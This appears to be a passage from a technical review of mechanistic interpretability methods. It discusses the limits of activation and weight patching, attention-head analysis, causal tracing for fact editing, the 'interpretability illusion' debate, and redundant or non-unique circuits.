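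Some mixing is unavoidable, because separating two quantities that always vary together requires making them differ. The best evidence comes from a patch that produces a specific, predicted answer, and a patch that only lowers the right answer's score is much weaker evidence. In the experiment with looped transformers, pattern patches usually made the model answer E, which was correct in neither run but was the expected answer if the head's attention weights choose which link to look up. Random damage would be unlikely to produce that result.

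### What the two prompts share

Patching can't detect computation that both prompts share, as the Eiffel Tower pair showed. In another example, from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Germany" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" with "America". Patching between these prompts finds components that respond to the difference between Merkel and Biden, but not those that determine that the answer should be a country.

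The prompts can also differ in too many ways. Merkel and Biden come from different continents as well as different countries, so a head that carries only the leader's continent might raise the score of "Germany" relative to "America" and seem to identify the country. Replacing Biden with Emmanuel Macron would test this. Merkel and Macron are both European, so such a head should then have no effect.

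Matched prompts are still useful despite both problems, because they isolate one difference. But the conclusion has to include the contrast being tested. This experiment can explain why the model said "Germany" rather than "America", given that it was going to name a country, but we would need another pair of prompts to explain why it named a country.

### Computing information or passing it on

A head's activation depends on everything before it, so a large patching effect may be due to earlier components. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to separate the head's own contribution from theirs by replacing weights instead of activations. They give the same prompt to a base model and a version of it fine-tuned to follow instructions, and copy the weights of one head or neuron from the fine-tuned model into the base model.

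For example, suppose training changed only one early neuron, which now outputs 1 when the prompt contains an instruction to use capital letters. A later head, which training did not change, copies the neuron's output to the end of the prompt.

| Change to the base model | Neuron's output | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Head gets its activation from the tuned model | 0 | 1 |
| Head gets its weights from the tuned model | 0 | 0 |
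| Neuron gets its weights from the tuned model | 1 | 1 |

Activation patching gives the head full credit, while weight patching gives it none and points to the neuron.

To score a real replacement, Sun and colleagues first compute a direction in the residual stream that represents an instruction. It is the average difference, in the tuned model, between prompts with and without that instruction. Let $F$ be the similarity between this direction and the residual stream at a chosen layer and position. The effect of component $c$ is the share of the gap between the models that its weights close, averaged over prompts:

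$$E_w(c) = \frac{F(\text{base model with tuned weights in } c) - F(\text{base model})}{F(\text{tuned model}) - F(\text{base model})}$$

One study tested six kinds of instruction, such as using no commas or writing in capitals, in three pairs of Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. In its main example, on writing in capitals in Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching picked out mostly heads in the middle layers and nearby neurons. Weight patching picked out mostly neurons in early layers, and the two lists overlapped little.

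Ablating a few of the top heads from activation patching sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads alone recovered little of it. Ablating the early neurons found by weight patching reduced performance more, and restoring them recovered much more. Sun and colleagues also traced which neurons feed the 20 strongest heads. Weight patching had also found an average of 34–37% of these neurons, depending on the model. This supports their account that early neurons carry what the model learned about the instruction and the heads collect and route it.

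The evidence that heads themselves store little is weaker. Some heads share keys and values, so the researchers replaced only a head's query and output weights, leaving out any effect of changes to its keys and values. They also screened neurons with a gradient estimate, which took 28 seconds for the largest model, compared with about 20 days to test every neuron exactly. The two methods agreed on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in the smallest model but only 49% in the largest.

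Weight patching also can't detect what the two models share. If the base model already had most of the components needed to write in capitals, those components would score zero. The method finds where training changed the model, which isn't always where a capability resides, and it requires a suitable pair of models.

A head that passes information on can still be important. The decision heads in the persuasion study copy whichever option they attend to, so their attention largely determines the answer, even though they may encode nothing about the question. An activation patch is good evidence of where a choice takes effect, but much poorer evidence of where the basis for that choice comes from.

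### The same head on other text

Researchers usually name a head after what it does on the prompts they tested. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, built a tool at Anthropic for examining heads across ordinary text and used it on Claude Haiku 3.5. One of their examples is an early head that earlier work had found to help calculate the width of a line of text. It attends from one line break to the previous one. But it also does two unrelated things:

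- *Years:* the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first.
- *Long words:* the tokenizer splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head again attends from the second part to the first.

These three behaviours account for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues saw. The head's queries, keys and outputs also form separate clusters for the three behaviours, which suggests that they are distinct inside the model. But the description of the second behaviour was incomplete. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, although the tokenizer splits every year up to 1999 in the same way.

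Another head was known for choosing the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most were of that kind. It seems to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, for example when classifying the sentiment of a text or continuing a dialogue. Luger and colleagues suspect this is a single general behaviour, but they are not fully convinced, partly because they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test.

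A third head shows that a clear result on narrow prompts can still be incomplete. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and say all are in one country, though one is elsewhere. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. This fits the head's geometry, in which a country's query points away from the keys of its own cities (average cosine similarity of −0.47) and is nearly orthogonal to those of foreign cities (0.01).

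On ordinary text the pattern was much less clear. In one passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a", because an earlier head had written information about Zambia at that position. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. That fits the idea that the head responds to mismatches, but nobody could have seen it from the words alone. Other examples didn't involve places.

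The narrow results can still be correct. If a patch shows that the first head affects where a model breaks a line, that remains true whatever it does with years. But someone who removes the head to change line breaks should expect other effects. Luger and colleagues report that a head's behaviour on all text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. Their few case studies can't show how common each kind of mismatch is, because the researchers selected the heads and chose the line-width head for having behaviours that were easy to separate.

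### Finding a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit a model's knowledge. Their editing method, ROME, changes one MLP weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer, for example that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work better in the layers where tracing locates a fact.

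They used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they traced the effect of restoring MLP outputs in a window of five layers, and separately edited the fact at nine different layers. They scored an edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible increase. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits scored 99% on average, but the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its edit score was −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

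| What predicts the success of an edit | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

One possible explanation is that there was little for tracing to predict, because ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four editing methods and five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much more to predict, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added only about 3 points even on a task designed to resemble it, in which the model had to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name.

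Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, but only some do. Later layers build on the running total in the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. They still think that causal tracing reveals where a model carries factual information, but this is a different question from where best to intervene.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree about causal tracing but not about localisation in general. They distinguish layers that look up a fact from later components that turn it into an answer. Ranking components by their effect on the output tends to favour the later ones. Editing those may hide a fact without removing it, and the model may still use the fact when the question is asked in a different form.

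They tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by changing the sport that the models associate with certain athletes. They fine-tuned only selected components and kept the number of trainable parameters equal across the methods they compared. Edits to the lookup layers carried over much better to multiple-choice versions of the questions, with an advantage of more than 40% over the other methods in how often the model chose the new sport.

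Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. The retraining test was informative for only one of their tasks. In another task, for example, they changed the sport of every basketball player, so relearning the sport of some players suggested the sport of the rest.

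Patching can still help find where to edit. Guo and colleagues found the lookup layers for the sports facts with probes, but for a broader set of facts they used path patching, first to find the components that write the answer, then to find the MLPs that affect the answer through them. The approach that failed chose where to edit solely by the effect on the output. In the persuasion study, patching also led directly to a useful edit, the correction to the decision heads' keys.

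### How an unused direction can produce an effect

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, offer another reason why an edit can work in a layer that doesn't store the fact. Their argument concerns patches that replace only part of an activation. An activation is a list of numbers, and a researcher may suspect that one direction in this space represents a particular property. If $v$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the patch replaces the recipient's component along $v$ with the donor's:

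$$a^{\text{patched}} = a^R + \big(v \cdot a^D - v \cdot a^R\big)\, v$$

They illustrate what can go wrong using a network with one input $x$, three hidden values and one output. The hidden values are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second value plus the third, so the network returns its input. The first value has no connection to the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output.

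Suppose the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5:

| Direction patched | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second equally, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the donor and recipient differ only in the disconnected first value. But the patch spreads this difference along the whole direction, which moves the dormant second value from 0 to 2 and creates hidden values that no input would produce. The output is exactly what a successful patch should give, although neither value contributes to the output when the network runs normally.

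MLP layers have many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, an MLP has 3,072 hidden values but adds a vector of only 768 numbers to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation therefore have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in the John and Mary task, where the output of the S-inhibition heads determines which name position the name movers attend to less. The MLP in layer 8 comes between these two groups of heads but contributes little to the task.

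The researchers used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it has a desired effect on the answer. The donor and recipient prompts differed only in the order of the first two names. A successful patch reverses the position signal and makes the model give the repeated name. In the table, a reduction of 100% means the model on average no longer prefers either name.

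| What the patch replaces | Reduction in logit difference | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

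Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, but patching the MLP's whole activation slightly helped the model. Removing the part of the direction that has no connection to the output also eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both tests. All information from earlier layers at that position has to pass through the residual stream, so none of it can bypass the patch.

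The conference version of the study, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), reports that training could find an even stronger direction after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. It also extends the result to 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, where patching a direction in an MLP could change one fact into the other even when patching the whole MLP had almost no effect. The researchers prove that for each such patch, some ROME-style edit gives the same MLP output at the patched token. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a dormant route in a layer that never stored the fact, which would explain Hase and colleagues' result.

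Patching a whole head avoids this problem because the head's entire output comes from a real run. A related problem remains when two heads always cancel each other, because patching one alone can have a large effect even though the pair contributes nothing. It is worth patching them together too.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call these results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Geiger, who helped develop distributed alignment search, is an author of both the reply and the conference version of the original study. The reply makes three main objections.

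The test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. In the small network, the third hidden value does carry the signal, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching only the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

This calculation depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. The formula for patching a direction requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the part to that length brings the output back to 5. The same happens for the supposedly illusory direction, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in a network with a single output. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the distinction is artificial in their small network, because rotating the hidden values swaps the roles of the two directions. In a real model, a similar change would have to mix activations from different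 components.

The second objection is that the MLP direction reversed only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch can halve the logit difference just by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true, but the John and Mary model starts with a logit difference of about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. Reducing that difference by 46.7% lowers the odds to roughly 6.5 to 1. Several components usually contribute to a signal, so one of them can have a substantial effect without reversing the answer.

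Wu and colleagues' experiments illustrate this. They trained directions in each head of layer 8 separately, and none reversed any answers. The two most important heads together reversed fewer than 20% of answers, while a direction in the combined output of all the layer's heads reversed about 48%.

The third objection is the strongest. For factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may show only that training can find some way to produce a given answer. Wu and colleagues say researchers should train on many examples and test on new ones. The conference version also says the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. Overfitting doesn't explain the John and Mary result, which held on separate test prompts.

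The remaining disagreement is partly about the purpose of the experiment. Wu and colleagues consider a dormant route a real fact about the network, which is right if the goal is to control the model. But a route that was inactive when the model gave its original answer can't explain why it gave that answer.

### When several causes are each enough

Patching can understate a component's importance as well as overstate it. Suppose two stones hit a bottle at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken without one of the stones, so if we test whether the outcome depends on each stone separately, we will conclude that neither was a cause.

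Overdetermination occurs when two heads both contribute to the answer and either would be enough to produce it alone. In self-repair, by contrast, a backup contributes little until the main component fails. Two redundant heads form an OR gate, so noising either one alone has little effect, while denoising either one restores the answer. But denoising shows only that each head is sufficient, not how to divide the credit when both are active.

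Scoring by logit difference instead of accuracy doesn't always reveal redundant heads. If two heads send identical signals to a later component that responds only to the maximum of the two, removing one signal doesn't change the logit difference.

### When several circuits fit the same behaviour

Suppose five heads each add 1 to the right answer's score, and the model gets the answer right when the total is at least 3. Any three heads are then enough, so there are ten possible groups. A search for the smallest circuit that preserves the answer would return one of them, though the other nine would pass the same test. Which one it returns may depend on the order in which it tests the heads, as ACDC's results do. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically claim only that a circuit is sufficient, not that it is the smallest one. Sufficiency also doesn't show that the circuit is the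 only one that works.

More data won't always settle which description of a network is right. Wu and colleagues point out that there are two ways to describe how a network that computes $x - x + x$ copies its input. Either the first term carries the input and the other two cancel, or the third term carries it and the first two cancel. If the donor's input is $x'$, patching the first term gives $x' - x + x = x'$, patching the third gives $x - x + x' = x'$, and patching the second gives $x - x' + x = 2x - x'$.

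Joint patches don't help either. Swapping the first and third terms leaves the sum unchanged, so every patch of one has a counterpart for the other with exactly the same result. No combination of patches, on any input, gives a reason to prefer one description. In a real model, the two terms might come from heads with different inputs or different roles on other text, and an experimenter could test those differences. Without such differences, patching can't determine which of the two terms is responsible.
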